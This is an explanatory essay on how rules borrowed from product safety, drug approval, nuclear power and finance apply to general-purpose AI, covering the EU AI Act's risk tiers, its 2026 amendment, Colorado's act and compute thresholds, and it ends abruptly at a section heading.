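# Rules Borrowed from Other Industries for Governing AI, and Where They Fail to Fit

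## How rules from other industries came to be proposed for AI

Governments usually regulate a new technology by adapting rules from another industry, and people have proposed many such adaptations for artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union's AI Act follows the EU's law on product safety. Other proposals would require an agency to approve AI models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs, or would license AI developers like operators of nuclear reactors. Others are modeled on the stress tests that bank supervisors run, or on the industry body that polices American stockbrokers.

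A regulatory template is an existing set of rules from one industry that lawmakers copy, in whole or in part, for another. Every template has four parts: the thing regulated, the trigger that brings a product or firm under the rules, the evidence the rules require, and the decision based on that evidence. In drug law, the thing regulated is a medicine for a stated disease, the trigger is a company's wish to sell it, the evidence comes mainly from trials on patients, and the decision is whether the agency approves it. Lawmakers can copy these parts separately, which causes much of the confusion. For example, a bill might require test results, as drug law does, but give no official the power to refuse a sale. People may call that "an FDA for AI", but it works as a disclosure rule.

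### Why lawmakers borrow, and what comes along unnoticed

An existing regulatory scheme comes with experienced inspectors and institutions that have survived lawsuits, lobbying and disasters. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024), in *When Code Isn't Law*, point out that oversight by an expert agency has succeeded in aviation and nuclear power. They propose adapting that model for AI, because an AI system's behaviour emerges from training and nobody can check it directly against a written specification.

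Borrowed rules also appeal because they use terms judges already understand, such as "defect" and "licence". The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review of 55 analogies for AI, adds that officials often find it easier to extend an old law than to pass a new one. Extending it also lets them avoid reopening disputes about the law's purpose or renegotiating a compromise that took years to reach. People also tend to see a new dispute through the categories they know best.

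Once lawmakers call AI a "product", product-safety law seems the natural way to regulate it. The Institute for Law & AI warns that this framing can miss risks that arise during development and harms to fundamental rights that do not resemble consumer injuries. Testing schemes borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals raise a similar problem. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) observes that they assume a technology's risks can be specified and contained in advance. A bill that adopts such a scheme also adopts this assumption, even if it never states it.

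### How developers make and change a general-purpose model

General-purpose models are AI models that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the development of these models in stages.

After collecting and cleaning data, developers begin pretraining. They feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm corrects the model's mistakes by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for a particular task.

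Post-training turns the base model into something useful. One method is fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, such as radiology images. Another is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good answers and penalise bad ones, using human judgement or, for mathematics and code, automatic checks. Teams alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Post-training needs far less computing power than pretraining, but much recent progress has come from it and from letting models compute for longer on each question. A model can therefore become markedly more capable without being pretrained again.

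Developers then build the model into a system. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. Developers can also create an AI agent by giving the model tools, such as a memory, a browser or control of a computer, and software that lets it plan and act over many steps. Adding a tool changes what the system can do even if the model's weights stay the same.

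Providers (the companies that develop an AI model or system and put it on the market) keep changing it after release. They fine-tune it again, connect it to new databases and fix faults that users report. Some also let customers fine-tune a model for their own needs. Providers lose most of their control when they release a model with open weights, which means publishing its parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. Users can then remove the safeguards, and they need not install later corrections. Hosting sites can take down their copies, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the provider cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

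### One model sold in three ways

Suppose a provider has trained a model called M. Members of the public use M as a chatbot and ask it about homework, tax returns and chest pains. Other companies' software sends M requests and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). A bank uses M to sort complaints, a clinic to draft medical notes and a recruiter to rank applicants. These companies are deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their own work. Subscribers can also run M as an agent that operates their computer, opening the browser, filling in forms, installing programs and sending email. All three products run on the same weights. Every month the provider replaces M with a new version, which may have more fine-tuning, a new tool or a stricter filter. The provider does not publish M's weights, though a rival may publish those of a similar model.

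M is fictional but ordinary. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model that, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, could fill in online forms, update customer records, and install and test software. It was available both in ChatGPT and through the API. Its successor reached ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the API on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

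Each template grew up around a particular kind of product or firm and depends on facts that held there. Seven of these assumptions bear on a model like M:

- The maker can state what the product is for, and customers mostly use it that way.
- The product that the regulator examined is the one that customers go on using.
- A product's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use.
- The worst accident has an upper limit, which engineers can estimate beforehand.
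- Different losses have a common measure, such as money, so that a regulator can add and compare them.
- The regulator knows which firms it supervises, and the list changes slowly.
- After an accident a court can trace the cause, and the party responsible can afford to pay.

### The borrowing from 2017 to 2026

In 2017 Greg Allen and Taniel Chan studied how the US government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technologies, looking for lessons for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) includes their study among the 43 it reviews. Calls for an "FDA for algorithms" also date from 2017. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, which draws on product law, in 2021. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made general-purpose models famous, OpenAI's leaders suggested an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. By the time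 the AI Act entered into force in 2024, government institutes in Britain and the United States were developing evaluation methods and "safety cases" (structured arguments that a system is safe) taken from high-reliability engineering. In 2025 the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose models, and California passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting. By 2026 there were plans for an industry-run regulator like the one for brokers, and some researchers had moved on from the training of models to their daily operation. *Beyond Training* (2026) looks for precedents for governing daily operation in finance, pharmaceuticals and aviation.

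### Arguing by analogy

In *Regulatory Analogies, LLMs, and Generative AI*, Goodman finds that advocates of regulation compare AI to nuclear weapons, consumer products, pharmaceuticals and pollution. She expects the law to borrow from many precedents rather than follow a single one.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think this habit is the problem, and call it the "analogy trap". Their example is cryptocurrency, which US authorities treat as property for tax, as a commodity for one regulator, and as a security when it passes a legal test for investments. They think the AI Act similarly treats AI sometimes as a product, sometimes as infrastructure, and sometimes as an intermediary that owes its users information. Each category brings its own rules, and no one has worked out how the rules fit together. They concede that policymakers often borrow rules successfully, but argue that the method is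 inadequate for AI. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, and limiting the power of these systems with federalism and the separation of powers, ideas that are themselves borrowed from constitutional law. Their criticism is more persuasive than their proposal, and the proposal suggests how hard it is to reason about a new technology without an older model.

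*Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, makes a different complaint. It cites a psychological finding that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing, and argues that regulators did this when European telephone rules discouraged investment in rival broadband networks. Its older example is Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk at least sixty yards ahead of a self-propelled vehicle. The rule slowed travellers down to guard against bolting, a danger that came from horses. People also learned to expect slow vehicles, and the essay argues that more of them were harmed after the repeal as a result. It offers no casualty figures to support this, but Parliament did take thirty-one years to get rid of the rule. The essay advises resisting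 the rush to regulate and learning from experience, which is sound only if society can withstand the early mistakes.

In an interview with AEI, Bronwyn Howell argues that product-safety thinking developed around a single provider that controlled the whole chain of production. An AI product, however, may contain open-source software from upstream, and downstream developers may use it in ways no one had listed.

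Those who defend analogies mostly accept these differences. The Institute for Law & AI holds that an analogy cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose, and that the danger is in using one without reflection. It cites a 2011 experiment in which participants who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards policing and punishment, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. The metaphor shifted opinion, but a majority of the second group still preferred law and order.

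Hatz goes further and argues that a comparison can be useful because the two fields differ. She finds three such uses in the nuclear literature. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that make strategic problems easier to describe. Failed nuclear policies serve as warnings, and ambitious past proposals make it respectable to discuss ambitious ones now. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes one cautionary episode. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Physicists who wanted credit for their discoveries refused, and his fallback plan, to have journals hold back sensitive papers, proved hard to carry out. People who propose secrecy in AI research can learn from this episode even if they don't think AI resembles nuclear technology.

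Hatz defends borrowing ideas, but she accepts that transferring a policy directly requires a much closer likeness, so the two camps disagree less than they seem to. A law that copies a trigger or a required test is a direct transfer. For such a law, the critics ask the better question, which is whether the facts that the trigger or test depended on also hold for AI.

The most suitable precedent may differ from one AI system to the next. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) argues that the choice depends on what AI turns out to be like. If it poses serious risks, needs substantial resources and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor, an international structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit it. If it poses minimal risks, the looser model used for the internet may be enough. If it is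 dangerous and easy to obtain, genetic engineering is a closer precedent.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) borrows mechanisms from clinical research and civil aviation, including independent evaluation, compulsory disclosure and the sharing of information about incidents, as interventions to try out in a simulation of the AI industry. The paper calls the analogies imperfect, partly because experts disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what a clinical trial should. But a mechanism that fails in a simulation does less harm than a law that fails.

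### Microsoft's case studies

Microsoft, which would itself be subject to many of the rules, made the broadest attempt to collect such lessons. It started from the premise that "governance is not a blank slate", in the words of its *AI Testing and Evaluation*. In December 2024 its Office of Responsible AI brought together outside experts from eight fields: civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. Microsoft published their case studies in June 2025, along with a podcast and a summary, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*. In August it added a white paper with recommendations for policymakers.

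All eight groups of experts described trade-offs between safety, efficiency and innovation, and all agreed that early decisions are hard to scale down or undo. Stewart Baker, who wrote on cybersecurity, spoke of the "DNA" of the historical moment in which people design a testing scheme. The fields differ most in how they use tests. Aviation, drugs, devices and nuclear power require strict testing before a product reaches the market, usually because of past disasters. Cybersecurity and bank supervision use tests more to learn about changing risks.

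Amanda Craig Deckard, who directs public policy in the same office, described one side effect of this emphasis in the closing episode of the Microsoft podcast. Drug regulators have limited staff and concentrate them on approval, so the follow-up studies they require after a drug goes on sale do not always happen. Software has had little testing before sale, and researchers have developed a custom of reporting flaws to the maker, sometimes receiving a "bug bounty".

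Microsoft draws its lessons about general-purpose technology mainly from genome editing and nanoscience, where risks become easier to assess once someone has chosen an application. It concludes that evaluators should examine finished systems where they are used, as well as the underlying models. This is reasonable, and it also suits a large developer, because testing in context places part of the work on customers. Microsoft says that no analogy fits AI perfectly.

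The individual studies are often more useful than the common lessons, since they describe what a scheme needs to work. Kathryn Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, explains why American regulators could run a tough and public stress test on banks in early 2009. Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to rescue any bank that failed the test and could not raise money from investors. A legislature could easily copy the test, but without such a reserve, regulators would hesitate to publish bad results that might start a panic.

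## Risk tiers that sort AI by its intended use

In drafting the AI Act, the European Commission adopted nearly all of the EU's product-safety scheme, including its standards bodies, testing firms and inspectors. The scheme sorts goods by the use their makers declare. It has worked for decades for toys, lifts and pressure cookers, whose makers know what their products will be used for. Providers of general-purpose models often do not know how their models will be used, or have commercial reasons to be vague about it.

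### How a toy gets its CE mark

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set "essential requirements", the results a product must achieve, and left the engineering to others. A toy for small children, for example, must not have parts that a child could choke on. At the Commission's request, European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, write harmonised standards, which turn each requirement into something a laboratory can measure, such as the size of a test cylinder into which no loose part may fit. Makers don't have to follow the standards, but those who do gain a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must treat the product as lawful unless they find evidence against it.

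Before selling the toy, the maker carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check against the essential requirements. If the standards cover all the hazards and the maker has followed them, it can do the check itself. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a national government has authorised. The maker then signs a declaration and prints the CE mark on the toy. No public agency approves the toy before sale. Inspectors from market surveillance authorities check goods already on sale and can order a recall.

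A product's declared use determines which law applies, which hazards the maker must test for and which kinds of misuse the maker should expect. A children's doll has to pass the toy rules, but a decorative doll for adults does not if the maker marks it as a collector's item for people aged 14 and over. Buyers and inspectors can believe that label because it usually matches the doll itself, its price and the shops that stock it.

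### Four tiers

The AI Act applies this scheme to some AI systems, bans a few others and puts lighter duties on the rest. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview presents the result as a four-level pyramid.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Provider's duties | Deployer's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | One of nine practices, such as social scoring or emotion recognition at work | Not to market it | Not to use it |
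| High-risk | A safety role in a product under Annex I, or a use on the list in Annex III | Manage risks, check training data, keep technical documents, build in logs and human oversight, test accuracy and security, assess conformity, affix the CE mark, report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs, tell the people it affects |
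| Transparency | Chatbots, and systems that generate content, recognise emotions or categorise people by their bodies | Tell users that they are dealing with AI, and put machine-readable marks on generated content | Disclose deepfakes, AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, and the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation |
| Everything else | No listed use | Support the AI literacy of staff | Support the AI literacy of staff |

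The tiers can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is subject to both the transparency duties and the high-risk ones, and the literacy duty covers everyone. Public bodies, lenders and some insurers must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it.

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk in two ways. Under Annex I, a system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside assessment under EU law, as many lifts and medical devices do. Annex III covers only particular standalone uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe this list as exhaustive, so a harmful use missing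 from it is not covered until the Commission amends the annex.

A provider can exempt a system with a listed use from the high-risk tier if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, prepares material for a human assessment, improves work that a person has already finished, or detects departures from earlier decisions. Systems that profile individuals never qualify. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, writes down its reasons and enters the system in an EU database. Adding a human reviewer is not enough to exempt a system. In the European Commission's view, a reviewer does not change what the system is for, and the law already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

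Of the eight areas in Annex III, only biometrics can currently involve an outside tester, known as a notified body. A firm that sells software for marking exams or sorting CVs assesses its own product, signs its own declaration and applies the CE mark. The mark therefore reflects the firm's own judgement, backed by the threat of inspections and fines. The EU treats many ordinary goods this way, and it is a weaker check than the term "high-risk" suggests.

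### The same model in different tiers

Suppose a software firm uses M, the fictional general-purpose model from the previous section, to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and a recruiter buys it. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that the Commission's draft treats a tool that scores, ranks or shortlists candidates as high-risk when its rankings are the main input to the decision. The software firm is the provider of this high-risk system and the recruiter is its deployer. The firm is responsible for the quality of the training data, although it never saw any of M's. It therefore needs help from M's provider, and the Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and technical access the firm will get. The Act exempts most suppliers of free, open-source components from this duty, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

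A second company sells a tutoring app that runs on M. When the app explains fractions to a pupil, its provider only has to make clear that the pupil is talking to a machine. If the company adds a feature that marks the pupil's work for a school, or uses the marks to steer what the pupil learns next, the app moves into the high-risk tier, because Annex III lists the evaluation of learning outcomes. Using M to write code falls in the lowest tier, apart from the transparency duties that apply to any chatbot, even though the weights are identical in all these cases.

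Now a headteacher opens the tutoring app, pastes in forty applications for a teaching post and asks for a ranking. Nobody has altered M or the app. Article 25 of the Act deals with changes of role like this one. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
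- substantially modifies such a system, and it remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The school has arguably done the last of these. If so, it takes on the provider's duties, and the tutoring company is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system". The school must then run a risk-management process, write technical documentation, carry out a conformity assessment and apply a CE mark, even though it only rents the app. A parent who used the same app to choose a babysitter would not have a deployer's duties, because the Act exempts purely personal use.

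It is unclear whether one typed request changes a system's intended purpose. DLA Piper (2026), an international law firm, argues that the user of a tool like ChatGPT or Copilot determines its specific use, and so may take on a provider's obligations when that use is high-risk. The Act's definition suggests otherwise, because it bases intended purpose on the materials the provider supplies. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. On the law firm's reading, an employee could give their employer a manufacturer's obligations by typing one sentence, probably without either of them noticing. An inspector would also have trouble noticing, because the only trace would be a line in the chat history.

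Agents make the boundaries even harder to find. A subscriber might tell M's agent to open the mailbox, read the applications, rank them and send polite refusals to the bottom half. Several of these steps look clerical on their own. The European Commission therefore proposes to judge linked systems as a whole when their combined purpose or output materially influences a decision about a person, and it names agentic systems as an example. This would stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting one product into harmless-looking modules. It would help less when the subscriber puts the steps together.

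### When the provider has no single use to declare

The Commission's 2021 proposal divided AI systems by risk and had no chapter on general-purpose models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that the Council and the Parliament added one before the law was finalized in 2024. That chapter puts separate duties on the providers of these models.

Most of the AI that worried lawmakers before ChatGPT made predictions. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) explains why such systems always have a known use. The developer has to choose a task before collecting examples with the right answers attached, such as old loan applications and a record of who repaid. Using the model for something else usually means building it again. The maker can therefore always state the model's purpose, and a regulator can look that purpose up in a list.

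Wang and Barocas describe one way of training generative models, in which developers remove words from ordinary text and train the model to restore them. This requires no decision about what the model will later do. People choose the tasks afterwards, by prompting or fine-tuning, and they need not know how the original was built. M's provider could truthfully have told an inspector in 2021 that M had no particular purpose. Under the proposal, M would have matched nothing in the high-risk list, and the duties would have fallen on whoever used it to build a recruitment or exam product.

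The final Act still classifies systems by intended purpose, which gives M's provider an obvious defence. Its terms of service can forbid customers to use M for recruitment, exam marking or credit scoring. The European Commission's draft guidelines limit this defence. Under them, a system's purpose depends on all the materials in which the provider describes it, including sales pages, instructions, contracts and technical documents. If these present the system as useful for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". Forbidding a use in the terms does not help a provider whose advertising promotes it.

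DLA Piper notes that many general-purpose providers advertise their products for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public administration, and thinks the draft "may set a high bar" for them. Suppose M's provider has a web page for recruiters that includes a customer testimonial. The provider's disclaimer would probably fail, making M's chatbot a high-risk system. The provider would then have to show that the chatbot works acceptably for recruitment, and perhaps for every other listed use that M is capable of. Few companies would want to write that technical file, so the practical choice is to remove the page and give up the market, or to sell and assess a separate recruitment product.

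These guidelines are a draft, and even a final version would not be binding. The European Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

A disclaimer that holds also frees the provider from having to help a customer who converts its system to a high-risk use. Normally, the original provider must give the customer documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. Article 25(2) lifts these duties if the provider has told customers plainly not to convert the system to a high-risk use. In the headteacher's case, a careful exclusion by the tutoring company would leave the school with a manufacturer's duties and no right under that paragraph to the information it would need to fulfil them.

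A fair argument for this rule is that a company that has refused a market should not have to support customers who enter it anyway. The rule's weakness is that a provider can exclude a use just by saying so. A collector's doll is visibly unsuited to a toddler, but M is just as good at ranking applicants after its provider forbids that use. The provider could train M to decline such requests, but the draft guidelines concentrate on how a provider describes its system and do not make refusal a condition of the exclusion.

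### The case for sorting by use, and what it misses

Wang and Barocas nevertheless recommend that regulation target uses and impacts. They argue that the harms of generative AI have little in common. A children's story raises questions about suitable content and creative rights, a legal draft about invented citations and client confidentiality, and a piece of code about security holes. A rule for all three would have to leave out the details that make each one dangerous. It could rely only on technical properties, such as the model's size, which they consider poor proxies for harm.

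Use-based rules also continue to apply as technology changes. The Annex III entry for recruitment does not mention any technique, so it covers both a simple scoring formula from 2015 and a tool built on a language model. A rejected applicant would have the same complaint about either one. Nobody had to rewrite the entry when language models arrived.

The same paper gives reasons to doubt the scheme's next step, the test before sale. With a predictive system, evaluators can hold back some examples and check the system's answers against the known outcomes. The test has a clear target and a limited scope, and other evaluators can repeat it. With a generative model, they usually test broad abilities such as reasoning, and the results are little help in predicting performance on a particular job. Results also change with the prompt and with any fine-tuning. The maker of the CV-ranking tool is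 in a better position than M's provider, because it has a specific task and can test on real applications. But its results hold only for the prompt and the version of M that it tested, and M's provider replaces M every month. So use-based rules work best for companies that build on a model for a particular use, though even their test results go out of date faster than those for a lift.

Critics of use-based rules worry more about dangers that no company will declare as a use. M's provider will not list breaking into computer networks as an intended purpose, but someone may still ask M for help with it. Product law requires makers to consider foreseeable misuse, but the AI Act puts that duty only on providers of high-risk systems, so a chatbot outside that tier is exempt, however capable. Some hazards arise before a model is used at all, such as the theft of its weights from the developer.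 A defect in M would affect the recruiter, the school and the programmer at once, but the tiers would leave three separate providers to look for it, two of them with hardly any duty to do so.

EU lawmakers have accepted part of this criticism. Besides the chapter on general-purpose models, they adopted a new ban that does not depend on declared purpose alone. From 2 December 2026, it covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the law if it markets a system for that purpose, or if it markets one that lacks reasonable safeguards and whose design, training or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. The regulation mentions data cleaning, refusal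 training and content filters as possible safeguards. For deployers, the ban still depends on what they use the system for.

A provider cannot avoid this ban by adding a sentence to its terms of service. The approach is hard to extend to the rest of the Act, though. Testers can check whether a system will produce a forbidden image, but a ranked list of forty names looks much the same whether it ranks job applicants or chess players, so a filter on M's output would have little basis for blocking one and allowing the other.

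### The 2026 amendment

The new ban came in an amending law whose main purpose was to delay the high-risk rules. It moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Parliament approved the law in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline.

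The European Parliament and Council postponed the rules mainly because the harmonised standards were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to supervise the rules. They argued that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs beyond what was justified. The record on standards supports them. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management in companies that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026, as European Parliament Research reports. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) notes that the Commission also missed its own February deadline for the classification guidelines, which came out as a draft on 19 May.

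These delays showed how much of the product-safety scheme lies outside the legislation. Legislators could copy the presumption of conformity into the Act in a sentence, but it was useless without standards. Engineers who had spent decades agreeing on how to test toys had no comparable experience with software that sorts people.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) reports that much of the Act is unchanged, including the existing bans, the duties on general-purpose models and most of the transparency rules, which have generally applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose content generators were already on the market received four extra months to add machine-readable marks. The amendment also narrowed the Annex I route, so a component that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger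 health or safety. It also removed machinery almost entirely from the Act's high-risk regime, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

One of the amendment's transitional rules still follows the logic of physical goods. High-risk systems on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The European Parliament and Council explain the rule by distinguishing a "type and model" of AI system from its "individual units". Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it may go on selling others of the same design. This distinction is clear for an industrial robot, but a CV-ranking tool built on M has no units in this sense, and its behaviour may shift every month as the underlying model changes. If each new version of M counts as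 a significant change, the tool could lose its exemption within a month. If no new version counts, a company could launch a tool in November 2027 and keep it outside the high-risk rules for years.

Critics attacked the amendment from opposite sides. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and writes that Brussels only bought itself time. Raposo objects that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later deadline leaves those demands largely in place. Some civil society groups saw the amendment as a retreat from rights they had fought for, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the AI research project ALFIE.

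The EU did use the amendment to gain time, as critics charge, and the standards needed that time. By December 2027 engineers may well have agreed on how to test a CV-ranking tool for accuracy and bias. But such a standard will not settle whether M's chatbot is a CV-ranking tool. The amendment did not change the definition of intended purpose, so that question is left to the guidelines and, eventually, the courts.

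### Colorado's different trigger

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, tried to regulate high-risk AI without relying so heavily on declared purpose. It defined a high-risk system as one that, when deployed, makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one, including decisions on jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Under that definition, the app in the headteacher's request was clearly high-risk in that use because it helped to decide who got a job, however the tutoring company had described it in its brochure. The act also exempted ordinary chatbots whose terms of use prohibited discriminatory or harmful content, unless they became a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

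The school would have remained a deployer, without having to become a manufacturer. Its duties were to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, assess the system's impact, notify applicants, and give rejected applicants reasons and a chance to appeal. The act required no CE mark, and only the state's attorney general could enforce it. It was narrower than the EU's law because its duty of care covered only discrimination.

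Developers' duties under the act, however, did depend on intended use. Developers owed reasonable care against discrimination arising from the "intended and contracted uses" of their systems, so a tutoring company that never contracted for recruitment could have argued that it owed the rejected teachers nothing. In 2025 Colorado's legislature also delayed its act, moving the start date from February to June 2026.

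## Compute, capability and company size as substitutes for intended use

When a provider declares no particular use for its model, regulators cannot classify the model by looking up its use in a list. Lawmakers have therefore turned to things they can measure without knowing the use: the computation used to train the model, the model's capabilities, and the size of the company behind it. The EU relies mainly on computation, although its legal test concerns capabilities.

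### Which models the EU covers

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models applies to any model that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A small company might struggle to tell whether that describes its product, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps chips perform) and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is roughly the computation needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large data set. The Commission allows exceptions. A speech-transcription model trained with ten times the threshold is not covered because it does only one task, while a model below the threshold is covered if it does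 many tasks well.

Providers of these models must write technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Act exempts providers of most free, open-source models from the documentation and representative requirements, on the reasoning that published weights and architecture make a model transparent. These providers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary, because weights reveal little about the training data. A provider loses the exemption if it charges for the model, or if it offers the model only on its own site and shows users paid advertisements.

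None of this obliges a provider to look for dangers and reduce them. That duty applies only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the open-source exemption does not cover.

### A term from finance with a new meaning

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that one institution's collapse will bring down others because they have lent to one another or hold the same assets. In the Act, it is a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread at scale through products built on those models. The effect on the market may come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples including chemical and biological incidents, loss of control,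 cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

Only spread, in the Act's idea of systemic risk, resembles the banker's idea. Suppose ten thousand companies had built a modest, ageing model into their products and someone found a flaw in it. A bank supervisor would call that systemic, but the Act would put the model in its systemic-risk class only if the Commission decided that its impact matched that of the most advanced models.

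A model belongs to the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials cannot easily measure this, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run begins.

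The provider can contest the presumption, for example with benchmark results showing that its model lags behind. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage a systemic risk that still exists. The Commission can also designate models that fall below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of 60 independent experts.

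The Commission expects the bar for "most advanced" to rise as models improve, so a provider could argue in 2028 that its 2026 model no longer qualifies. Dropping older models makes sense if the concern is unfamiliar abilities, since researchers will understand those models better by then. But a model that can help someone break into computer networks will be just as good at it two years later, and whether it is less dangerous depends on how much network security has improved.

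### Counting the operations

Providers can estimate training compute from the design of the model or from the hardware. A common approximation for the first method is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. The model spends about two operations per parameter on processing each token and about four on working out how to correct its weights. Suppose the fictional model M has 200 billion parameters and went through 15 trillion tokens in pretraining. That makes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

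The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reached. If M's provider used 20,000 chips for 26 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that, the answer is again about 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

Under the Act's preamble, the total includes all computation meant to raise a model's capabilities before deployment, such as fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. If post-training made up a fifth of M's total, that total would be about 2.3 × 10^25, and M's provider would have to notify.

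A company that alters someone else's model may itself become a provider. The Commission's test is whether the alteration used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Suppose a software firm downloads an open-weight model as large as M and fine-tunes it for legal work on a billion tokens of contracts, going through them three times. This takes 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP. A third of the original's total is about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly two thousand times as much, so the firm would have to process over six trillion tokens to exceed the threshold.

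If a firm modifying a model does not know how much compute was used to train the original and cannot estimate it, its threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. A firm that exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on the duties for that class, though its documentation need only cover its own changes.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* keeps the rule and adds that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. The Commission reasons that a change this large will alter the model in ways the original provider could not have foreseen. But a small change can do that too. Removing the refusals from an open-weight model takes very little computation and may greatly increase its risk. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat someone who does this as a provider,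 though it would first have to learn of the change.

The Commission uses no such fraction for the provider's own changes. It treats everything the provider does to a model after the main pretraining run, before or after release, as part of one life cycle. M's monthly versions are therefore all the same model, and the duty to assess its risks never lapses. This avoids the difficulty, under the high-risk rules, of deciding when a system has changed enough to count as new.

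### The extra duties and the Code of Practice

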